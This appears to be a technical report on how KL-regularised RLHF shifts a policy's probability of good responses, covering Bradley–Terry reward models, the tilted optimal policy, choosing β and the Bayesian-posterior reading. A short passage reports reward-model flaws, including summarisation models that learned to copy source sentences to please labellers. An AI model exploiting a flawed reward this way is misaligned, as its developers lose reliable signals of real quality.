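# How KL-regularised reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a policy's probability on good responses

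## What is trained, and what counts as a good response?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, build a numerical score from them, and then change the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence keeps the model from changing too much. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this combination to make a model continue stories in a chosen style and summarise articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

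This kind of training moves probability from some responses to others. For any prompt, we can add up the probability the model gives to all the responses that count as good, and track how that total changes during training.

### A policy over whole responses

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response:

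$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the complete response and $y_k$ is its $k$-th token. For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over complete responses. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In this setting the model is the policy and the entire response is a single action, so each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

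Individual responses have very small probabilities. If every token in a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. A model can still be quite likely to answer well, because many different wordings may be good. This report therefore tracks the total probability of all good responses rather than the probability of any single one.

### Where the reward comes from

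People are poor at grading text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that their labellers could not give consistent fine-grained scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. So they showed labellers four responses to the same prompt and asked for the best one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which gave a comparison for every pair.

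A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

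The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices most probable.

The formula also gives a rough scale for differences in reward. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Under the formula, two independent labellers would agree that often on a pair of responses whose rewards differ by about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so 1.6 is only an order-of-magnitude guide.

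Some tasks need no reward model because a program can check the response, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Training with such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Lecture 10* of his course on RLHF, Lambert describes it as the same training loop with a different source of reward. The reward is often binary, and *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Barke, 2026) gives the standard case of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. The objective below is the same whether $r$ comes from people or from a checker.

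### The reference policy and the objective

Before reinforcement learning starts, developers usually fine-tune the model on written demonstrations of good behaviour. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy in training begins as an identical copy and then moves away, and KL divergence measures how far it has gone on a given prompt:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln w(y), \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

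The formula averages the natural logarithm of $w$ over responses drawn from the current policy, where $w$ is the factor by which a response's probability has changed since the start. A response that has doubled in probability contributes 0.693, and one that has halved contributes −0.693. The average is zero when the current and starting policies are identical and positive otherwise.

Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence generally changes its value. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which machine-learning papers call the reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. It becomes large when the policy puts much of its probability on responses that the reference would hardly ever produce. The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \pi)$, averages over the reference's responses.

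The RLHF objective for a prompt is the expected reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The goal of training is to maximise the average of $J$ over prompts. Because the KL term is an average over the policy's responses, $J$ is the mean over those responses of a penalised reward, $r(x,y) - \beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. In practice developers often apply the penalty token by token, which gives the same total because the log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens.

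*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the coefficient β as setting how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for including this penalty. It favours varied output and keeps the policy among the kind of responses on which the reward model's scores are still valid. In their story-writing tasks it also helped define the task, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Lambert lists several recipes from 2026 that drop the penalty, which is the case β = 0.

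Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), β multiplies the reward in the formula for the best policy, so a large β means a weak penalty, and a reader has to take its reciprocal to compare it with a penalty weight. Kim and Barke write λ for the penalty weight.

### The good set

Fix a prompt and let $G$, the good set, contain every response that counts as good. The good-response probability is the policy's total on that set,

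$$p = \sum_{y \in G} \pi(y \mid x),$$

and $p_0$ is the same sum under the reference policy. With a binary reward the good set is simply the set of responses that earn 1. The expected reward is then $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$, and the objective becomes $p - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. A reward model with graded scores needs a cut-off, which somebody has to choose. The comparisons cannot supply one, because they only say which of two responses is better and both may be bad.

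The log-odds of a good response are the natural logarithm of its odds, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.8 has odds of 4 and log-odds of 1.386, and 0.2 has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of −1.386. The same change in $p$ changes the log-odds more when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.41. Log-odds are useful here because reward and penalty act on them by addition. They are infinite when $p$ is exactly 0 or 1, so they only apply when the policy gives some probability to both good and bad responses.

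The log-odds of $p$, which describe what the policy will produce, can be confused with those in the Bradley–Terry model, where a difference in reward is the log-odds that a labeller will prefer one response to another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides responses into good and bad in the same way but uses $p$ for the total probability of bad responses, which reverses the sign of the log-odds.

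Consider a prompt with only four possible responses:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 0.20 |

The good set is {A, B}, so $p_0 = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2$ and the log-odds start at −1.386. A accounts for three quarters of the good probability, and C for three quarters of the bad. Real prompts have more than four possible responses, but four are enough to distinguish a change in the total good probability from a change in how it is split between A and B.

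Suppose an update doubles the probabilities of A and B, to 0.30 and 0.10, and lowers C and D to 0.45 and 0.15. The good-response probability rises to 0.4 and the log-odds to −0.405. The KL divergence is $0.4 \ln 2 + 0.6 \ln 0.75$, or about 0.105. The objective rises from 0.2 to 0.295 if β is 1 but falls to 0.191 if β is 2, so the update improves on the reference policy only in the first case.

So far, "good" has meant good according to the reward, which may differ from what is actually good. Unit tests may pass a faulty program because they cover only a few cases, and a checker may reject a correct answer that it fails to recognise. Rad and colleagues model these errors as false positives and false negatives, each with its own rate. Human comparisons can also be wrong, though their errors are harder to sort into two kinds. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole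 sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers warned that fitting human ratings well does not show that the ratings capture what people care about. To keep the mathematics simple, we first assume that the two meanings of "good" agree, so that C and D really are bad, and drop this assumption when we discuss faulty rewards.

### Why β needs a reward scale

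The objective has two invariances, meaning changes that leave the best policy the same. The first is to add the same constant $b$ to the reward of every response to a prompt. This raises every policy's expected reward by $b$ and leaves the KL term unchanged, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In the example, adding 5 to all four rewards changes the comparison at β = 1 from 0.2 against 0.295 to 5.2 against 5.295. Rafailov and colleagues state the result in general form, allowing the constant to differ between prompts. It must be the same for every response to a given prompt, so a bonus for longer answers, for example, can change the best policy.

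The reward model's zero point is also arbitrary. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point and developers can choose it. OpenAI's researchers shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. Such a shift can affect how noisy a practical algorithm's updates are, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

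The second invariance involves β as well. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number $c$ while β stays fixed does change the problem, but multiplying β by $c$ too restores it. Factoring $c$ out of the objective with the larger rewards and the old β shows why:

$$c\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = c\left( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \right)$$

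Multiplying the rewards by $c$ has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by $c$, because the two objectives differ only by the constant factor $c$. For example, a reward of 10 for A and B at β = 1 gives the same best policy as a reward of 1 at β = 0.1.

Kim and Barke found a practical case of this identity in training methods that give the model hints so that it finds correct solutions more often. If the hints multiply the frequency of all rewarded responses by a factor α and nobody corrects for it, the reward part of the gradient is multiplied by α but the penalty part is not, so the effective penalty becomes 1/α of what the developer specified. They simulated this with exact gradients on a small task, with α between 1/16 and 64. When α was above 1, the developer's specified objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell, even though the raw reward ended higher. When α was below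 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward. Changing the learning rate cannot undo the effect, because it rescales reward and penalty together.

Once shifts and scale are accounted for, only the ratio of reward differences to β remains. In the example, this ratio is Δ/β, where the reward gap Δ is the reward of good responses minus that of bad ones. For graded rewards, it is the full set of reward differences, each divided by β. The same ratio appears in the exact optimum of the objective, the tilted policy, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$.

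A β value therefore means little without the scale of the reward. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports 0.02 for most runs, which its researchers chose ad hoc because it led to a KL divergence they considered reasonable. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models. Whether 0.02 was the weaker penalty depends on how widely each reward model's scores were spread. One remedy is to fix the spread, as Ziegler and colleagues did by rescaling their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) did the same using the mean and standard deviation of the initial model's rewards, so that β values of 0.01 and 0.02 would be comparable across reward models. By the second invariance, dividing rewards by a standard deviation $s$ is equivalent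 to multiplying β by $s$.

Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the objective's optimum in the same way as dividing β by that constant. But a run that stops while the penalty is still small beside the reward would show little sign of a change in β. This may explain why *Unpacking DPO and PPO* found its training runs fairly robust to large differences in its reward models' output ranges.

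## Where does the probability end up if training reaches its optimum?

For each prompt, exactly one policy maximises the objective, and it has an explicit formula. The formula assumes that training can set the probability of every response freely, which isn't possible in a real network because its parameters are shared. It still describes the policy that the reward and penalty together push training towards, and we can use it to calculate the probability of a good response at the optimum.

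### The tilted policy

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising under a constraint. Fix the prompt, drop $x$ from the notation, and treat the probability of each response as a separate variable. The constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1. With ν as the multiplier, the function to maximise is

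$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \nu \left( 1 - \sum_y \pi(y) \right)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives, for every response,

$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \beta + \nu$$

The left-hand side is the penalised reward, and the right-hand side is the same for all responses. So at the optimum every response has the same penalised reward. If one response had a higher value than another, moving a little probability to it would raise the objective. Solving for $\pi(y)$ and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives the tilted policy:

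$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is strictly concave in the probabilities, so this is the only maximum. The derivation requires β to be positive and the rewards to have an upper limit.

$Z$ is a sum over all possible responses, far too many to add up for a real model. It cancels when we compare two responses:

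$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so in the running example A stays three times as likely as B at every β. A response that the reference never produces also has probability zero under π*, however high its reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) notes that a training method that aims at a tilted version of a frozen reference can likewise only preserve or reweight kinds of output that the reference already has.

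### Training as distribution matching

Substituting the formula for π* into the KL divergence between any policy π and π* gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \ln Z \right] = \ln Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

and therefore

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so raising the objective is the same as bringing the policy closer to π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, recommends thinking of KL-regularised training as matching a target distribution rather than maximising reward with a penalty.

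The identity explains why the trial update in the running example, which raised $p$ to 0.4, improved the objective at β = 1 but not at β = 2. At β = 1 the optimal good-response probability is 0.405, so the update almost reached the optimum, with an objective of 0.29535 against a maximum of 0.29539. At β = 2 the optimal probability is only 0.292, so the update overshot and ended up further from π* than the reference was, with a divergence of 0.027 against 0.022.

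A real network can represent only some distributions over responses. The identity still applies, so maximising the objective over any restricted set of policies selects the policy in that set with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. That policy may give good responses a different probability than π* does. Fan adds that practical algorithms optimise approximations to this objective, so the equivalence does not guarantee that they reach the closed-form optimum.

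We can separate the mismatch in the total probability of good responses from the mismatch in how a policy divides that total. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove an identity for mixtures of old and new behaviour that never overlap, and it applies equally to good and bad responses. Let $p^*$ be the good-response probability under π*, $B$ the set of bad responses, and $\pi_G$ and $\pi_B$ the policy's distributions within each set, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

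$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*) = p \ln \frac{p}{p^*} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-p^*} + p\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_G, \pi^*_G) + (1-p)\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_B, \pi^*_B)$$

A policy can give good responses the right total probability and still score badly. Suppose that, at β = 1, a policy matches π* on C and D but puts all of the optimal total for good responses, 0.405, on A. This split adds $0.405 \ln(4/3)$, or 0.116, to the divergence. The objective falls from 0.295 to 0.179, below the untrained reference's 0.2.

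### Adding up the good responses

To find $p^*$, add the tilted probabilities over the good set, do the same over the bad set, and divide. $Z$ cancels again:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{good}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{bad}]}$$

The two expectations are averages over the reference's own good and bad responses. If the reward takes only two values that differ by Δ, their ratio is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, and taking logarithms gives

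$$\ln \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}$$

Optimal training therefore adds Δ/β to the log-odds of a good response, whatever the starting point. In the running example, Δ is 1 and the log-odds start at −1.386.

| β | Added to log-odds | p* | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.303 | 0.101 | 0.447 | 0.149 |
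| 0.5 | 2 | 0.649 | 0.487 | 0.162 | 0.263 | 0.088 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.932 | 0.699 | 0.233 | 0.051 | 0.017 |

With graded rewards, the shift in log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the two expectations. These are averages of exponentials, so high-scoring responses contribute more than their probability alone would suggest. If a reward model scores A at 1, B at 2, C at 0 and D at 0.5, the average score under the reference is 1.25 for good responses and 0.125 for bad ones, a difference of 1.125. At β = 1 the log-odds rise by 1.21, fairly close to that difference. At β = 0.25 they rise by 5.71, whereas the difference divided by β is only 4.5. B has a quarter of the reference's good probability but contributes 95% of the average exponential in the good set. For a given β, the reward range limits the shift, however the scores are distributed.

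### What happens as the penalty weakens

The formulas become simpler in terms of $u = 1/\beta$, which grows as the penalty weakens. Differentiating the tilted policy gives

$$\frac{d\pi^*(y)}{du} = \pi^*(y) \left( r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] \right)$$

A response gains probability if its reward is above the current average under π* and loses it if its reward is below. Adding this up over the good set gives the rate of change of $p^*$:

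$$\frac{dp^*}{du} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\mathbf{1}_G, r) = p^*(1-p^*)(\bar r_G - \bar r_B)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_G$ is 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones, and $\bar r_G$ and $\bar r_B$ are the average rewards of good and bad responses under π*. The covariance is positive when good responses score higher on average than bad ones.

Dymetman states the corresponding result for the mean reward, whose derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*. A variance can't be negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the mean reward at the optimum, but it can lower the probability of a good response. If every good response has a higher reward than every bad one, $\bar r_G$ exceeds $\bar r_B$ however π* distributes its probability, so $p^*$ rises steadily as β falls. This condition always holds if good responses are defined by a cut-off on the reward, but it may not hold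 under other definitions.

For example, D could have a reward of 1.5, above the two good responses, with the other rewards unchanged from their original values. As β falls from infinity, $p^*$ first rises from 0.2, because C holds most of the bad probability and scores 0. It peaks at 0.268 when β is about 0.84. By then D has gained enough probability for the average bad response to score as well as the average good one. As β falls further, $p^*$ falls towards zero while the mean reward continues to rise.

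The factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ also makes the last few percentage points harder to gain. In the original example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises $p^*$ by 24 points. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.167 raises it by only 6 points, from 0.932 to 0.99.

### Choosing β for a target rate

The log-odds formula can be turned round to find the β that produces a chosen rate of good responses:

$$\beta = \frac{\Delta}{\ln \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}$$

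Dymetman calculates the β needed for a policy to be right 90% of the time when rewards are 0 and 1. β should be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it's right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, β should be infinite, because training with any finite β would raise the rate above the target. In the running example, where the reference is right 20% of the time, β should be 0.279.

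He concludes that β is a poor way to specify what developers want, and that comparing different base models at the same β confounds each model's quality with the target it received. He suggests instead choosing the target rate, estimating $p_0$ by running the checker on a batch of the reference's responses, and calculating β from the two.

We can choose β to bring a single prompt to a target rate, but a training run has many prompts with different values of $p_0$. One β shifts the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount, so their final rates differ. At β = 0.45, prompts that start at 10%, 50% and 90% would end at about 51%, 90% and 99%. An average over the batch hides these differences, and reaching 90% on every prompt would take a different β for each value of $p_0$.

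### The limit of a vanishing penalty

As β approaches zero in the running example, the probabilities of C and D approach zero, and those of A and B approach 0.75 and 0.25. This limit is the reference policy conditioned on giving a good response, with the bad responses removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Dymetman proves that π* converges to this distribution for any two-valued reward. He also shows that it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference of all policies that give only good responses. That divergence is $\ln(1/p_0)$, or 1.609 in the example.

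With graded rewards, the limit is narrower, because it is the reference policy conditioned on the highest reward that any response achieves. In the variant where B scores 2 and A scores 1, all the probability ends up on B, although A is also good.

If β is exactly zero and the reward is binary, the objective is just $p$, which equals 1 for every policy that gives only good responses, however it divides the probability between A and B. A small penalty breaks this tie in favour of the conditioned reference. At β = 0.01 the conditioned reference scores 0.984, compared with 0.981 for always answering A and 0.970 for always answering B. These differences shrink in proportion to β, and Dymetman argues that a network unable to represent the conditioned reference may instead concentrate on a few good responses.

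Making the conditioned reference the direct target of the reverse KL doesn't avoid the problem either. The conditioned reference gives bad responses zero probability, so the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that can produce one. This includes any ordinary language model, because its output layer gives every token some probability. The forward KL from the conditioned reference to π* is finite and equals $\ln(1/p^*)$, which is only 0.07 at β = 0.25.

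### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In Bayesian inference, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the reference as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence that the reward provides about each response, and the tilted policy π* as the posterior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a manageable family of distributions for the closest one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence and traces it to earlier work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference. Under this interpretation, the log-odds formula is Bayes' rule, with Δ/β as the log-likelihood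 ratio.

The evidence acts as a filter on the reference's responses. Adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, so we can subtract the highest reward from all of them, which puts $e^{r/\beta}$ between 0 and 1. If we then draw responses from the reference and keep each one with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, the kept responses follow π* exactly. In the running example at β = 1, this keeps every good response and 37% of the bad ones, so the good fraction of the kept responses is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.368) \approx 0.405$, as before. At β = 0.25, it keeps only 1.8% of the bad responses. As β approaches 0, that share falls to zero and the procedure becomes ordinary filtering, which Korbak and colleagues describe as a way of sampling from a posterior without fine-tuning.

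Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use this reading in *Conditioning Predictive Models* to ask what a given reward conditions the model on. The penalty sets the size of the update, and with no penalty the model treats the evidence as certain. If the reward is 1 when a cat is in the camera frame and 0 otherwise, maximising it is equivalent to conditioning on the cat being there. If the reward is how beautiful people find an image, the condition is unclear, because several different ones could explain a high score. They suggest asking people how likely it is that an output has some property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, $e^{r/\beta}$ is then the stated probability, and π* is the posterior given that the property holds.

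Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to justify the KL penalty, which could otherwise look like a practical fix. They argue that RLHF works because it matches the policy to a target distribution. They say that maximising reward without the penalty makes a model's output less fluent and varied, and that Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a forward KL and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF. Their argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because some developers have since trained reasoning models without a KL penalty. The posterior also gives little information about the path of training. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

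The equivalence is a theorem, but whether developers should want the posterior is disputed. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, we would not want a model that produced only the single best text. They concede that one good output may be enough for a translation or a summary. Even then, they see value in keeping a full distribution, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because comparing many samples often finds better answers than taking the most probable one.

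Critics reply that the best action is usually not random, and that a model should give whichever answer looks best given what it knows. If people want ten different suggestions, the reward can give less credit to an answer that resembles earlier ones. Critics consider staying close to web text an odd way to get that variety. On this view, the penalty is useful during training because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward model can follow, but there is no particular reason to think the optimum it produces is the right one.

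Defenders of the posterior argue that this relies too heavily on the reward. Human text contains knowledge and values that a reward model captures only in part, and a Bayesian would not discard a prior because of one unreliable source. They accept that developers may want a single best action from a system that acts in an environment, but they see a conditioned version of the original distribution as a natural goal for a system meant to predict or to answer questions from human knowledge.

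Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the reward. At β = 0.25, the posterior in the running example still gives 6.8% of its probability to C and D. If the reward is right about them, that 6.8% is wasted, and the critics have a strong case for a smaller β. If the checker has wrongly rejected D, the probability left on D is all that remains of a correct answer that the reference gives one time in five.

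## What limits do the reward range and the KL penalty set?

Calculating the optimal probability of a good response exactly requires the reward and reference probability of every possible response, which nobody has for a real model. The reward range $R$, the highest reward minus the lowest among possible responses to a prompt, is often easier to know. For example, a checker that awards 0 or 1 has $R = 1$. Together, $R$ and β limit how far the optimal policy can be from the reference policy, whatever the individual rewards are.

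### The limit on a single response

Let $m$ and $M$ be the lowest and highest rewards, so that $R = M - m$. The tilted policy multiplies each response's reference probability by

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The numerator lies between $e^{m/\beta}$ and $e^{M/\beta}$. So does $Z$, because it is the reference's average of the same exponentials. Dividing the largest possible numerator by the smallest possible $Z$, and the smallest by the largest, gives

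$$e^{-R/\beta} \le \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{R/\beta}$$

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, state this bound for rewards between 0 and 1.

No response reaches either limit exactly unless $R$ is zero. A response gains the full factor $e^{R/\beta}$ only if $Z$ equals $e^{m/\beta}$, which would require the reference to give all its probability to the lowest-scoring responses and none to the response in question. The factor comes close to the limit when a top-scoring response is very rare and almost everything else has the lowest reward.

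The limit is loose for common responses. In the running example at β = 0.5, it is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, but the probabilities of A and B rise only by a factor of 3.24. C and D fall to 0.44 times their reference probabilities, while the limit would allow a fall to 0.135 times. Multiplying the good responses' total reference probability of 0.2 by 7.39 would give a probability above 1, so a useful bound for common responses must account for the fact that probabilities sum to 1.

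### The limit on a set of responses

Log-odds do this. Take any set $S$ of responses whose total reference probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The addition that gave the odds of a good response works for $S$ too:

$$\frac{\text{odds of } S \text{ under } \pi^*}{\text{odds of } S \text{ under } \pi_{\text{ref}}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid y \in S]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid y \notin S]}$$

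Both expectations lie between $e^{m/\beta}$ and $e^{M/\beta}$, so their ratio lies between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$. The log-odds of $S$ therefore move by at most $R/\beta$ in either direction. This bound holds whether or not the reward is related to the property that defines $S$, so $S$ could be the good responses, the answers written in French or the answers that contain a particular mistake.

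The log-odds rise by the full $R/\beta$ when every response in $S$ earns the highest reward and every other response earns the lowest. When $S$ is the good set, this is the two-valued reward of the previous section. So, for a fixed β and reward range, no graded reward can give a higher $p^*$ than this two-valued reward.

A lower bound on the improvement needs a further assumption. Suppose every good response scores at least δ more than every bad one. The average exponential over the good set is then at least $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the average over the bad set, which gives

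$$\frac{\delta}{\beta} \le \ln \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - \ln \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \le \frac{R}{\beta}$$

The two limits are equal when δ equals $R$. If δ is smaller than $R$, the rise comes close to $\delta/\beta$ when nearly all good responses have one reward, nearly all bad responses have a reward δ lower, and the responses whose rewards widen the range to $R$ are very rare.

With $p_0 = 0.2$, β = 0.5, $R = 1$ and δ = 0.2, the log-odds rise by between 0.4 and 2, so $p^*$ is between 0.272 and 0.649. The position within this interval depends on which responses have the extreme rewards. The two reward assignments below use the same four numbers, and both have a range of 1 and a margin of 0.2:

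| Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Reward of D | p* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.549 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.361 |

In the top row, the most common good response has the highest reward and the most common bad response has the lowest. In the bottom row, the rarer good response has the highest reward and the rarer bad response has the lowest, and training at the same β raises the probability of good responses much less.

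The inequality also holds when δ is negative, which means that some bad response outscores some good one. In the earlier variant where D scores 1.5, δ is −0.5 and the range is 1.5, so at β = 0.25 the change in log-odds must lie between −2 and 6. It is actually −0.62. A learned reward model will probably misrank at least one pair among all possible responses, so its δ is usually negative and the inequality does not guarantee any improvement. A checker that makes no mistakes has δ = $R$, which gives the strongest possible guarantee.

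### Small changes to the reward

Nearly the same argument bounds how much the optimal policy changes when the reward changes. If two reward functions differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every response, the log-odds of any set of responses under their optimal policies differ by at most $2\epsilon/\beta$. This is because the odds contain a ratio of two average exponentials, and each changes by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon/\beta}$.

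*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a result of this kind to study how a provider of automated scores could recognise models trained on them. The evaluator adds 5% of the score range to a response's score if the response has a chosen feature, such as a style of quotation mark, and subtracts 5% if it has the opposite feature. At the KL-regularised optimum, this shifts the log-odds between two responses by at most $0.1R/\beta$. In all eight single-feature tests, models trained on the altered scores used the feature in correct answers more often than models trained on unaltered scores, with differences of 6 to 65 percentage points. Li and colleagues warn that their training algorithm rescales rewards, so its β does not correspond to the raw score range. The experiment shows that small reward changes can have large effects, but it does not test the numerical bound.

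Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, apply the idea to privacy. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one entry in its data can change its output probabilities only slightly. If one human comparison changes each response's fitted reward by at most $s$, it changes each response's optimal probability by a factor of at most $e^{2s/\beta}$. With $s$ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, that factor is 1.49. Because the optimal policy is already random, a response sampled from it has some privacy protection without added noise. The guarantee applies to responses sampled from the exact optimum, and releasing a trained network's parameters could reveal more.

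### Policies that are not optimal

Real training rarely reaches the tilted policy, so we also need limits that apply to other policies. If we record only whether a response is good or bad, the policy becomes a two-outcome distribution with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the reference becomes one with $p_0$ and $1-p_0$. The KL divergence between these two distributions can't exceed the divergence between the full ones:

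$$p \ln \frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-p_0} \le \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, by which discarding detail never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. It also follows from the decomposition in the previous section, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in place of π*. The terms that compare how the two policies distribute probability within the good set and within the bad set can't be negative, so dropping them never raises the sum. The two sides are equal when the policy keeps the reference's proportions within each set, as the tilted policy does for a two-valued reward.

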